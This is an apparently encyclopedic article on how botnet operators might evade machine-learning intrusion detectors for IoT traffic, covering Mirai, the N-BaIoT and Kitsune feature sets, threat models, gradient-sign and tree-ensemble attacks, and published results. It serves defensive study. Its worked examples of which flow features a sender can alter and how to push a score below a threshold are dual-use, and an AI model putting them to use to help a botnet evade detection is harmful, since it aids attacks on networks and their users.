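# Adversarial evasion of machine-learning detectors for IoT botnets

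## How machine learning detects IoT botnets in network traffic

An IoT botnet is a set of hijacked internet-connected devices, such as cameras, routers and television boxes, controlled by one operator. Operators use them mostly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve ordinary users. Cheap devices seldom have room for security software, so defenders usually look for signs of infection in network traffic instead. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors traffic at some point in a network and raises an alarm when it looks malicious. Many of these systems now use machine-learning models trained on recorded traffic to recognise either attacks or normal behaviour. Attackers can sometimes alter traffic so that a model labels it benign, a tactic called evasion. Researchers disagree about how much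 this matters outside the laboratory.

### How a device joins a botnet

Mirai is the malware that made IoT botnets widely known in 2016. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes a program with two parts, one for spreading and one for attacking. An infected device probed random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried usernames and passwords from a fixed list of 64 factory defaults. If a login worked, the infected device reported the address to a command-and-control server, a machine the operator controlled. The new victim then received the malware and began scanning too.

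After that, the device mostly waited for orders from the server, which specified a target and a type of flood. UDP floods send packets to the target without opening a connection. TCP floods can exhaust the memory the target uses to track connections, and HTTP floods request web pages faster than the target can deliver them.

Mirai's method was crude, but it spread quickly. It started from a single host on 1 August 2016, doubled every 76 minutes in its first hours and held 65,000 devices by the end of the day. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed it for seven months and recorded a peak of about 600,000 devices. In September it hit the journalist Brian Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. On 21 October a flood of traffic against Dyn, a company that looks up websites' numeric addresses, cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix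 and Twitter.

The source code had already become public at the end of September 2016, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, and other groups soon ran their own botnets. Bursztein's team found 33 clusters of command servers that shared no infrastructure. One variant added an attack on a flaw in home routers, but its bugs knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline as it tried to infect them.

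### The scale in 2026

Mirai is still the most common IoT malware. The security company Zscaler classified 92.9% of the unique IoT malware payloads it saw between September 2025 and August 2026 as Mirai, according to Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026).

The floods, however, have become far larger. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for websites and networks, recorded a 35-second flood of 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the one against Krebs, according to its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026). Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* links the flood to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, which Cloudflare treats as one network of between one and four million devices, most of them Android televisions. Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and in October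 2025 its operators used it to seed Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind a home network's own protection, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

On 19 March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had seized domains and servers behind the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets (*Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026). Canadian and German police acted against the alleged operators the same day. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, and their operators sold access to other criminals. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000.

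It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. In *More swarms, fewer giants*, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 network-layer attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and suggested that the police action might explain the drop. But the 805 attacks came in the three months directly after the seizures. The first quarter, when the botnets were still running, had only about 130, based on the half-year total of 935 in Cloudflare's previous report (Cloudflare, 2026). If the seizures reduced the number of these attacks, the effect took some months to appear.

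Smaller attacks kept growing in number. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 98% stayed under one gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Traffic it classed as Mirai's peaked in August at 57.23 petabytes. Cloudflare puts this at 46.5% of the quarter's network-layer bytes, but the same report gives a total of 272.6 petabytes, which would make the share 21%.

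An attack that lasts 35 seconds ends before an analyst can read the alert, so detection has to be automatic. Defenders can detect attacks near the target, as Cloudflare does when it filters floods on their way there, or near the source. Much of the research on machine learning and IoT botnets focuses on the source, the home or office network that contains an infected device such as a camera, and aims to find that device and disconnect it.

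### One connection through the detector

When a botnet operator orders a Mirai-infected security camera in an office to launch a SYN flood, the camera sends a stream of short packets that ask a server to open a connection. The office switch can copy all passing traffic to a detector, as Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) did in their laboratory for *N-BaIoT*. A parser then reads each packet's arrival time, size and addresses. Detectors of this kind can ignore the packet's contents, which encryption often hides.

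A single packet reveals very little. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Kitsune* that a SYN packet may be a legitimate attempt to reach a server or one of millions in a flood. The detector therefore has to summarise many packets before a model can classify them. Some systems build flow records, each of which summarises the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, with details such as the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. A record is usually complete only when the connection closes or falls silent. Other systems update statistics over a time window, such as the last second or minute, whenever a packet arrives, so they have new values to score at every packet.

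N-BaIoT and Kitsune both use time windows, and they share a set of features, the numbers that the model receives as its input. (The two teams overlap.) For each window the software computes 23 of them:

| What it measures | How it groups the traffic | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outbound packets (average and spread) | By sender's IP address; by sender's hardware and IP address together; by sender–receiver pair; by pair of ports | 8 |
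| Number of packets | The same four groupings | 4 |
| Gaps between packets (average, spread and number) | By sender–receiver pair | 3 |
| Packet sizes in both directions together, including their correlation | By sender–receiver pair; by pair of ports | 8 |

The five windows cover the last 100 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds, 1.5 seconds, 10 seconds and one minute. Each has 23 features, for a total of 115. Storing a minute of traffic for every pair of machines would overload a small router, so Kitsune keeps only running totals. For packet sizes, these are the number of packets N, the sum of their sizes LS and the sum of their squared sizes SS. The average is then LS/N and the variance is SS/N − (LS/N)². Before adding a new packet, Kitsune multiplies the old totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the time since the last packet and λ sets how quickly older packets lose weight, with a different value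 for each window.

When the camera starts its SYN flood, packet counts rise sharply. Packet sizes vary less because SYN packets are nearly identical, and traffic in the two directions no longer rises and falls together once the target stops answering. If the malware also forges the sender's address, as Mirai can, features grouped by sender show traffic from an address with no history on that network.

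The model turns the 115 numbers into one score, and the detector compares that score with a threshold, which its designers set by judgement. Meidan and colleagues took the average score on harmless traffic that they had held back from training, and added one standard deviation. That caught attacks very reliably but also flagged 5–7% of harmless instances. They therefore decided by majority vote over a run of consecutive instances. For each device, they chose the shortest run that gave no false alarms on the held-back traffic, which was between 20 and 82 instances. Kitsune instead multiplies the highest score seen in training by a sensitivity setting of one or more. In both systems, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes it easier for an attack to go undetected.

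If the score stays above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Meidan and colleagues suggest that the alarm should trigger the device's isolation. Their system took 174 milliseconds on average to detect an attack.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Older detectors search traffic for signatures, which are identifying patterns that analysts write after studying an attack. A signature for the first version of Mirai could look for logins with the 64 default passwords. It would seldom raise a false alarm, and an analyst could see at once why it had fired, but it would miss an infection through the router flaw until somebody wrote another signature. Variants that break in differently may still flood targets in much the same way, so a learned model that scores behaviour has a chance of catching a variant no analyst has seen.

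Supervised classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign. A random forest grows many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the device sent more than 500 packets in the last second. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the previous trees. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the output matches the labels. Published scores are high. For example, the survey *Machine Learning-Enabled IoT Security* (2022) mentions a neural network for smart-home networks with 99.42% accuracy.

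Mirsky and colleagues' slides presenting Kitsune describe the routine for maintaining such a classifier: collect packets, label them, train the network, deploy it, run it on every packet, and start again when a new attack appears. Labelling is slow and expensive, and normal traffic differs between networks, so labels from one office may not suit another. Mirsky and colleagues' more basic objection is that a classifier recognises only the classes in its training data, and nobody can collect every kind of attack in advance.

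Anomaly detectors avoid the problem by learning only what is normal. The usual tool in this field is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In N-BaIoT the 115 features pass through layers that narrow to a quarter of that size and then widen again. Trained only on a camera's ordinary traffic, the network learns to rebuild ordinary traffic well, and it rebuilds a flood badly. The reconstruction error serves as the score. Kitsune computes it as

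error = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

where the xᵢ are the n original features and the yᵢ the rebuilt ones. N-BaIoT trains one autoencoder for each device. Kitsune, which has to run on a cheap router, splits the features into small groups that tend to vary together and gives each group its own tiny autoencoder. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one score.

Anomaly detection suits IoT devices better than laptops because a device such as a thermostat does a few things regularly. The advantage shrinks as devices become more versatile. In the N-BaIoT experiments, the most false alarms came from a baby monitor with an intercom, motion and sound detection and several other sensors, even though it had supplied more training data than any other device. An anomaly detector also needs training traffic from before any infection. Meidan and colleagues recorded each device's normal traffic straight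 after installing it, but a camera that arrives already infected has no normal traffic to record.

### Four datasets and their scores

Researchers rarely have access to a company's live traffic, so most train and test detectors on a few public recordings. Of these, N-BaIoT is the closest to real botnets. Meidan and colleagues connected nine commercial products to an isolated laboratory network: two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam. They infected all nine with BASHLITE, an older IoT botnet family, and seven of them with Mirai. They then used their own command servers to order ten kinds of attack, two of which were scans for new victims and most of the others floods. The autoencoders learned from the first third of each device's harmless traffic, and the researchers tuned them on the second third and measured false alarms on the last.

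The system detected every attack from every device, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Three older anomaly-detection methods, trained on the same data, had average rates of 2.6%, 2.7% and 8.6%. Keeping false alarms low was harder than detecting the attacks, because a device such as a doorbell stands out when it suddenly floods the network.

To test Kitsune, Mirsky and colleagues recorded traffic from a working surveillance network of IP cameras and a separate IoT network, and attacked both in many ways. They report that Kitsune detected attacks about as well as anomaly detectors that process stored data in bulk, even when it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

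Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT both come from the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales. In Bot-IoT, virtual machines simulated household equipment such as a weather station and a smart fridge, while other machines launched floods, scans and data theft. Its labelled flow records suit supervised classifiers, but *Machine Learning-Enabled IoT Security* describes the dataset as extremely imbalanced, with vastly more attack records than harmless ones. ToN-IoT combines network traffic with sensor readings and operating-system logs, and its attacks extend beyond botnets to ransomware and password guessing. Detectors often achieve near-perfect scores on these datasets too, but flaws in the recordings make such scores hard to reproduce on a live network.

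### What the scores count

Papers most readily quote accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, but it is often the least informative measure. A program that called everything in Bot-IoT malicious would be almost perfectly accurate. Three other measures are more useful. To illustrate them with invented counts, suppose a detector sees 1,000 malicious flows and 99,000 benign ones, and the attacker then alters the malicious flows that the detector caught and sends them again.

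| Traffic | Flagged | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign flows | 693 | 98,307 | 99,000 |
| The 990 detected flows, after alteration | 594 | 396 | 990 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 990 of 1,000, or 99%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 693 of 99,000, or 0.7%. Because benign traffic is so plentiful, even this low rate produces 693 false alarms that someone has to deal with, out of 1,683 alarms in total.

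The attack success rate is the share of previously detected malicious inputs that the detector labels benign after the attacker alters them. Here, it is 396 of 990, or 40%. The ten flows that the detector missed from the start do not count, since the attacker had no need to change them. If those ten still go undetected, the detection rate falls from 99% to 59.4%.

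## What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A botnet operator who wants to evade a detector needs the traffic to still work as intended and the detector to label it benign. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker the same two goals. Either goal is easy alone, since a camera can pass a detector by sending nothing unusual, or flood a server at full speed if nobody monitors it. The goals conflict in a flood attack because it works by sending many packets in a short time, which also makes it easy to detect.

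Evading detection interferes with some attacks more than others. An infected device can scan for new victims slowly and still find them. A flood needs a lot of traffic, but a large botnet can divide it among many devices. If all of the one to four million devices behind the record flood took part, each sent only about 8 to 31 megabits per second on average.

### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker tampers with the training data, its labels or the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the inputs the model receives but doesn't change the model.

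An attacker might poison an office camera's detector by adding malicious traffic to the recording from which it learns what is normal, whereas evasion means changing the flood traffic that the camera sends. The taxonomy lists six capabilities that an attacker might have, including control over the training data, the model's parameters and its source code. Evasion requires only control over the deployed model's inputs and, in some versions, the ability to submit inputs and see the results. A botnet operator has part of this as soon as the camera is infected, because the malware controls what the camera sends.

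Poisoning usually requires more access than evasion. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that the training data is normally kept on a restricted machine or by the company that sells the detector. An infected device may influence a detector that retrains on live traffic, but the attacker cannot tell which traffic enters the training set. They conclude that poisoning can do great damage but that defenders can prevent it by protecting the data. Evasion may do less damage, but it is harder to prevent.

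Attacks also differ in which mistake they aim for. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The only wrong label that helps a botnet operator is "benign". The difference hardly matters for a malicious flow if the detector has just two labels, but if it has several labels for different kinds of attack, an untargeted change may only replace one alarm with another.

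### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, design and settings. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and say researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Some models return only a label, while others return a score, which is more useful to the attacker because it shows whether a change helped even when the label stayed the same. Recent methods can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

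Many attackers fall between these extremes, and the literature calls such attacks gray-box. An attacker might know which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore replace the single scale with five separate questions:

- Can the attacker read or change the training data?
- How many of the features does the attacker know?
- How much does the attacker know about the trained model?
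- Can the attacker find out how the detector labelled a given input?
- Can the attacker change only the traffic, or also the feature values computed from it?

Detectors tend to summarise traffic with the same few quantities, such as duration and packet count, so an experienced attacker can guess many of the features a detector uses. Debicha and colleagues add that published papers and well-known flow-recording programs list these features. The trained model is much harder to get because it runs on one of the best-protected machines in the network.

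Attackers also struggle to get feedback. A detector sends its alerts to an administrator, so the attacker normally learns nothing unless the detector also blocks traffic automatically. If an alarm isolated the camera, as Meidan and colleagues suggest, the attacker could infer that the detector had flagged it, but would lose the device.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has never seen the training data. This attacker is weaker than the one in the usual black-box experiment. Black-box attacks on a model offered as an online service need only the access that ordinary users have, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical kind. A network detector has no ordinary users, so this reason doesn't apply to it. An attacker without feedback can still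 train a substitute model and hope that traffic that fools the substitute also fools the real detector.

Debicha and colleagues' threat model assumes an outsider who studies the network from a distance, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues' assumes an attacker who already controls a device inside it. A botnet operator who has infected a camera on the monitored network already has that inside position.

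### What a sender can change in a flow

Controlling the camera does not mean controlling every number in the flow record. Debicha and colleagues sort 13 common flow features by how much power the sender has over them:

| Sender's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Sets directly | Duration; packets sent; bytes sent |
| Changes only through other features | Total packets; total bytes; packets per second overall, sent and received |
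| Cannot set | Packets received; bytes received; protocol; source port; destination port |

Suppose the camera sends 10 packets over two seconds and receives 6 in reply. The record shows 16 packets in total and a rate of 8 per second, made up of 5 outbound and 3 inbound. If the malware leaves longer gaps between packets, so that the same exchange takes four seconds, the rates fall to 4, 2.5 and 1.5. Lengthening the gaps therefore changes the duration and all three rates, including the inbound rate, even though the replies themselves stay the same.

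The sender cannot choose the packet count, duration and outbound rate independently. If 10 packets are sent over two seconds, the outbound rate must be 5 per second. Someone who edits the record directly can enter any rate.

Debicha and colleagues describe small changes: stretching a one-second gap to 1.1 seconds, adding one packet to a flow of ten, or padding a 500-byte packet with 20 more bytes. Such changes must also follow the protocol's rules and keep the attack working.

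Treating server replies and port numbers as fixed is a simplification that slightly understates what the attacker can change. A server replies only to what it receives, so the sender has some influence over the replies. Malware can also often choose its own source port, though the service under attack usually determines the destination port.

Time-window features are harder to change independently. Of the 23 features that N-BaIoT computes for each window, eight combine packet sizes from both directions of traffic, and the sender controls only one direction. The five windows also overlap. A packet that falls within the last 100 milliseconds also counts towards the last minute, so delaying it changes many of the 115 features together.

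### The smallest change that crosses the threshold

Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem. Let x be the list of features for a malicious flow, δ the change to each feature, s the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise the size of δ, subject to s(x + δ) < τ and x + δ ∈ A

where A is the set of allowed inputs. For a botnet, A should contain only the feature values that a working attack could produce. Much of the disagreement about evasion comes down to what belongs in A, and whether altered feature values correspond to real traffic is the hardest part of it.

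Two research groups independently developed versions of this idea in 2013, according to Vassilev and colleagues. One looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, while the other pushed the score as far as possible towards benign, so that the model would misclassify the input with high confidence. Researchers often combine the two by limiting the size of the change to ε and looking for the most benign score within that limit. They then typically report the detection rate at a given ε.

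Which change is "smallest" depends on whether one measures the largest change to any single feature, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, or the number of features that change. In image recognition, the change is kept small so that a person looking at the picture won't notice it. Nobody looks at flow records that way. A botnet attacker needs the flood to still work, and the size of δ is a poor guide to whether it will. Adding a lot of padding might barely weaken the flood, while a modest cut in the packet rate could leave the target unharmed.

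The same statement covers anomaly detectors, with the reconstruction error as the score. N-BaIoT's majority vote makes the problem harder because the attacker has to bring at least half of a run of 20 to 82 consecutive instances below the threshold, rather than one.

### The fast gradient sign method

The best-known way to find such a change comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to follow on a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. Here is an invented one with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

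score = 0.8 × packets sent − 0.5 × duration + 0.3 × bytes sent − 0.3

The detector treats many packets and bytes as signs of an attack and a long duration as a sign of ordinary traffic. A malicious flow with the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.56 − 0.10 + 0.18 − 0.3 = 0.34, so the detector flags it.

Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most ε. Lowering the packet count by ε reduces the score by 0.8ε, raising the duration by ε reduces it by 0.5ε, and lowering the byte count by ε reduces it by 0.3ε. The total reduction, 1.6ε, is the largest possible within the limit because every feature has moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. The score drops below zero once 1.6ε exceeds 0.34, which requires changing each feature by just over 0.2125. At exactly 0.2125, the features are 0.4875, 0.4125 and 0.3875, and the score is zero. To reach zero by changing only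 the packet count, the attacker would have to lower it by 0.425, twice as much.

The attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight to choose the direction, which gives the method its name. But if each scale starts at zero, the step leaves the flow with 30% fewer packets and makes it last about twice as long, so it delivers packets at roughly a third of the original rate. The operator could make up the difference by opening more flows, unless the detector also counts all the packets a device sends, as N-BaIoT does.

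The attacker needs an even larger step if it cannot control every feature. Suppose the third feature measured something the sender could not set, such as bytes received. The other two weights add up to 1.3, so the step would have to grow to about 0.26.

More features make evasion easier. If a detector has n features and the average size of a weight is m, the method can shift the score by εmn. With 115 features of weight 0.1 and the same starting score of 0.34, the shift is 11.5ε, so a step of about 0.03 is enough. Each feature changes only slightly, but all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03, a tenth of what the attacker needs. This calculation assumes that the attacker can change all 115 features independently, which N-BaIoT's overlapping windows don't allow.

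A neural network has no single list of weights that does this job. It does have a gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the current input. The general formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's internal weights, y for the correct label and J for the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. Each feature moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For the linear detector, this gives exactly the step worked out above. For a network it is an approximation, since the slopes change as the input moves. The basic iterative method therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent does much the same, and returns the input to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.

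Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a network's output is less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. This casts doubt on the original explanation, although the method does work on many networks.

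Small changes to traffic features can also evade detection, though the results depend heavily on the neural network. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five neural networks on the same 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated company traffic. An ε of 0.1 allowed each feature to change by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. At ε = 0.02, all five networks still detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows. At 0.1, the network with one hidden layer detected 70% and the network with five hidden layers detected none. The five-layer network's accuracy was still 80% because about 80% of the flows were benign.

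Every network had the same number of features, so that number cannot explain the gap. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute it to the extra complexity of the deeper networks. But the network with four hidden layers did slightly better than the one with three, and some of the deeper networks also had wider layers, so depth was not the only difference between them.

### Evading models that have no gradient

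The fast gradient sign method does not work directly on decision trees. Suppose a tree checks whether a device sent more than 500 packets in the last second, and a camera sent 520. Lowering the count to 519 does not change the result, so the slope is zero and the attacker cannot use it to choose a direction. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds more tree-based models to a combined detector partly for this reason. But lowering the count to 500 does change the result, so an attacker who can find the cut-offs can attack the tree without using a slope.

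Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the exact nearest input that evades a tree ensemble, or prove that none exists. They turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that the variables represent the nodes of the trees, the constraints come from the structure of the model, and the goal is to stay as close as possible to the original input. Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster, approximate version. On handwritten digits, they found both random forests and boosted trees "extremely susceptible to evasions".

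The exact search requires full knowledge of the trees. An attacker who can only query the model for its score can make random changes and keep those that help. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, is highly susceptible to this search. An attacker can also compute the changes on a neural network and try the altered inputs on the trees, as *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) does with a random forest.

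An attacker who can search for an evasion may not find one. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applied the exact method to trees trained on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another public traffic dataset. Even with ε at 0.5, the random forest still detected 98.8% to 99.3% of the altered attack flows, and XGBoost detected 99.3% to 99.7%. This is much stronger evidence than a failed random search, because no other algorithm could do better within the same limits.

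So the missing gradient is a fairly minor obstacle. Evasion depends more on how far a malicious flow lies from the cut-offs that would change the trees' vote, and whether the attacker can move it that far. The distance was short for the digits but usually too long for this traffic.

### The first experiments on Bot-IoT

In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, Ibitoye, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) ran what they believed to be the first test of adversarial examples against a deep-learning detector for IoT networks. They used a reduced version of Bot-IoT with about 3.6 million flow records. Their neural network sorted flows into five classes: DDoS, denial of service from a single source (DoS), reconnaissance, data theft and normal traffic. White-box, untargeted attacks reduced its accuracy from 95.1% to 24% with the fast gradient sign method,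 18% with the basic iterative method and 31% with projected gradient descent.

They also tested a self-normalising network, which keeps the values passing between its layers on a steady scale. It was less accurate on unaltered traffic but resisted attacks better. Both networks were more resistant when the researchers skipped the usual step of scaling the features to a common range, but this made them much less accurate on unaltered traffic.

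Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 18%, but the share of attacks that would have gone undetected could be far lower than that drop suggests. Of the 733,705 test records, 97.5% were DDoS or DoS and only 107 were normal. Labelling a DDoS flow as DoS counted as an error, even though a detector would still have raised an alarm.

Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, tried both poisoning and evasion on the same dataset. For poisoning, they flipped up to half of the training labels of a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Flipping half at random reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 44.1%, which is unsurprising because it leaves no information in the labels. Flipping the labels closest to the boundary reduced accuracy only to 61.0% and left the detection rate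 at 91.3%, although they had expected it to do more damage than random flipping.

The evasion attack used the fast gradient sign method against two neural networks, one with two labels and the other with five classes. Both networks used ten features, each scaled from −1 to 1. The attack increased ε in steps of 0.1 up to 1, at which point every feature moved by half its range.

| Network and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Recall at ε = 1 |
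|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, targeted | 99.6% | 92.7% | 56.3% |
| Two labels, untargeted | 99.6% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| Five classes, targeted | 95.6% | 42.1% | 49.3% |
| Five classes, untargeted | 95.6% | 14.1% | 24.9% |

In the first row, an accuracy of 92.7% means that the network missed at most about 7% of the malicious flows, because the test set has only 107 benign records. Recall is normally another name for the detection rate, but the 56.3% reported here must measure something else, perhaps an average over both labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues treat it as the detection rate and warn that almost half of the attacks go undetected while accuracy stays above 90%. The accuracy and recall in the second row are consistent, and suggest that about 23% of malicious flows went undetected after an enormous change to every feature.

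The five-class network was more fragile. Under the untargeted attack, its accuracy fell steeply as ε rose to 0.1 and changed little after that. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors would still have raised an alert, but for the wrong type of attack. They report, however, that the network labelled a large portion of the altered DDoS and DoS flows as benign, which is what a botnet operator would want.

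Both teams edited the numbers in finished flow records without changing any packets. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore list the 2019 experiment as a feature-space attack by someone with full knowledge of the features and the model. The features in both studies included the rate of packets returning from the destination and a sequence number assigned by Argus, the program that produced the flow records. The fast gradient sign method changed both along with the other features, although malware on a camera can't set either.

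## The case that evasion is a systemic weakness

Some security specialists see attacks like these as evidence of a flaw in machine learning itself. A systemic weakness comes from how engineers build a whole class of systems, so it recurs across products and, unlike a local bug in one product, can't be removed with a single patch. If evasion is systemic, an office that switches to a competitor's detector will probably remain open to the same kind of attack.

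### A vulnerability in the algorithm

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published vulnerability note VU#425163. Such notes usually concern a particular product, but this one covers any neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting its weights in small steps that tend to reduce its error. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and wrote that the usual kind of model "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it". In the cases it knew of, attackers needed between seconds and weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

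CERT/CC did not name or notify any vendors because its note was generic. It knew of no specific practical solution, but it advised training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder without guaranteeing protection, and adding other defences around the model. The note's examples are speech recognition, facial recognition and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road. None involves network traffic, but CERT/CC added that protection is particularly important for security tools, which routinely receive hostile input.

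Nobody had rated the flaw's severity. The note gives a score of 0 out of 10, but every component of the score is blank, so the 0 is not a judgement that the flaw is harmless.

According to CERT/CC's formal statement, an attacker can take an input x and find another input x′ that differs from x by less than some arbitrary ε but receives a different label. This is false if ε can be any distance, however small. No change of less than 0.2125 per feature gets the malicious flow past the earlier linear detector, which is a neural network of the simplest kind. elShehaby and Matrawy's five networks also withstood very small changes, though a better attack might have been more effective. The defensible claim is that a modest change is often enough, and that the size needed depends on the model and the flow. The statement also leaves open whether any real traffic would produce x′.

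The note's formal statement does not cover random forests or gradient-boosted trees, because they are not neural networks. Autoencoders such as those in N-BaIoT are a borderline case. They are neural networks, but the statement covers models that assign labels, and an autoencoder assigns them only with an added threshold. The note's reasoning still extends to autoencoders fairly easily.

Tree-based models raise a harder problem for CERT/CC's diagnosis. Kantchelian and colleagues found that random forests trained on handwritten digits were very easy to evade. Random forests aren't trained with gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be the whole cause. If there is a common cause, it must be something that both kinds of model do.

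### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Comiter (2019) argued in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that these attacks "are not bugs in code that can be fixed," because they exploit limits inherent in the methods. Ordinary security flaws usually come from a programmer's or user's mistake, which can be found and corrected. A model can remain open to attack even if its code is flawless and nobody has tampered with its training data.

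Comiter considers evasion a systemic weakness because models learn statistical patterns from examples, and those patterns may hold only for the kinds of variation in the examples. A collection of stop-sign photographs might include signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but it can't include every possible arrangement of tape on a sign. Attackers have an advantage because a finite training set can't cover an unlimited number of possible alterations. Similarly, the training data for an office camera's detector may include floods as Mirai and BASHLITE normally send them, but not every other way to send a flood.

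This leaves open why a pattern that predicts so well should be so easy to break. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They use "feature" broadly, for any quantity that a model can compute from its input. Let y be +1 for a malicious flow and −1 for a benign one, and let f(x) be a feature that tends to be positive for malicious flows. The feature is useful if

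average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst change within the allowed limits:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A fragile feature predicts the label on unaltered data but not after an attacker alters the input. Training optimizes a model for accuracy on unaltered data, so the model uses any feature that predicts the label, fragile or not.

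In a hypothetical example, malware in the training recordings nearly always sends packets at even intervals, while household devices seldom do. A feature that measures evenness gives +1 for 95% of malicious flows and −1 for 95% of benign ones, so the average of y · f(x) is 0.9. Malware can vary its intervals slightly with almost no effort, which turns the feature to −1 for every malicious flow. If benign traffic stays the same and there are equal numbers of each kind of flow, the average falls to (−1 + 0.9)/2, or −0.05, which is slightly worse than random guessing. The number of packets sent per second is much less fragile, since an operator can lower it only by weakening the flood, but training a model for accuracy does not favor the packet rate over the intervals.

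Ilyas and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on images. They slightly altered each training image until a standard model assigned it to another class, for example classifying a dog as a cat, and then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. But a new model trained only on them did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have carried information, invisible to people, that helps a model recognise real cats.

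This is the best argument for calling evasion systemic, because it implies that a more accurate model trained in the same way might not be any safer. It also suggests that separately trained models will share weaknesses if their training data contains the same fragile features, which would help an attacker who can't inspect the detector.

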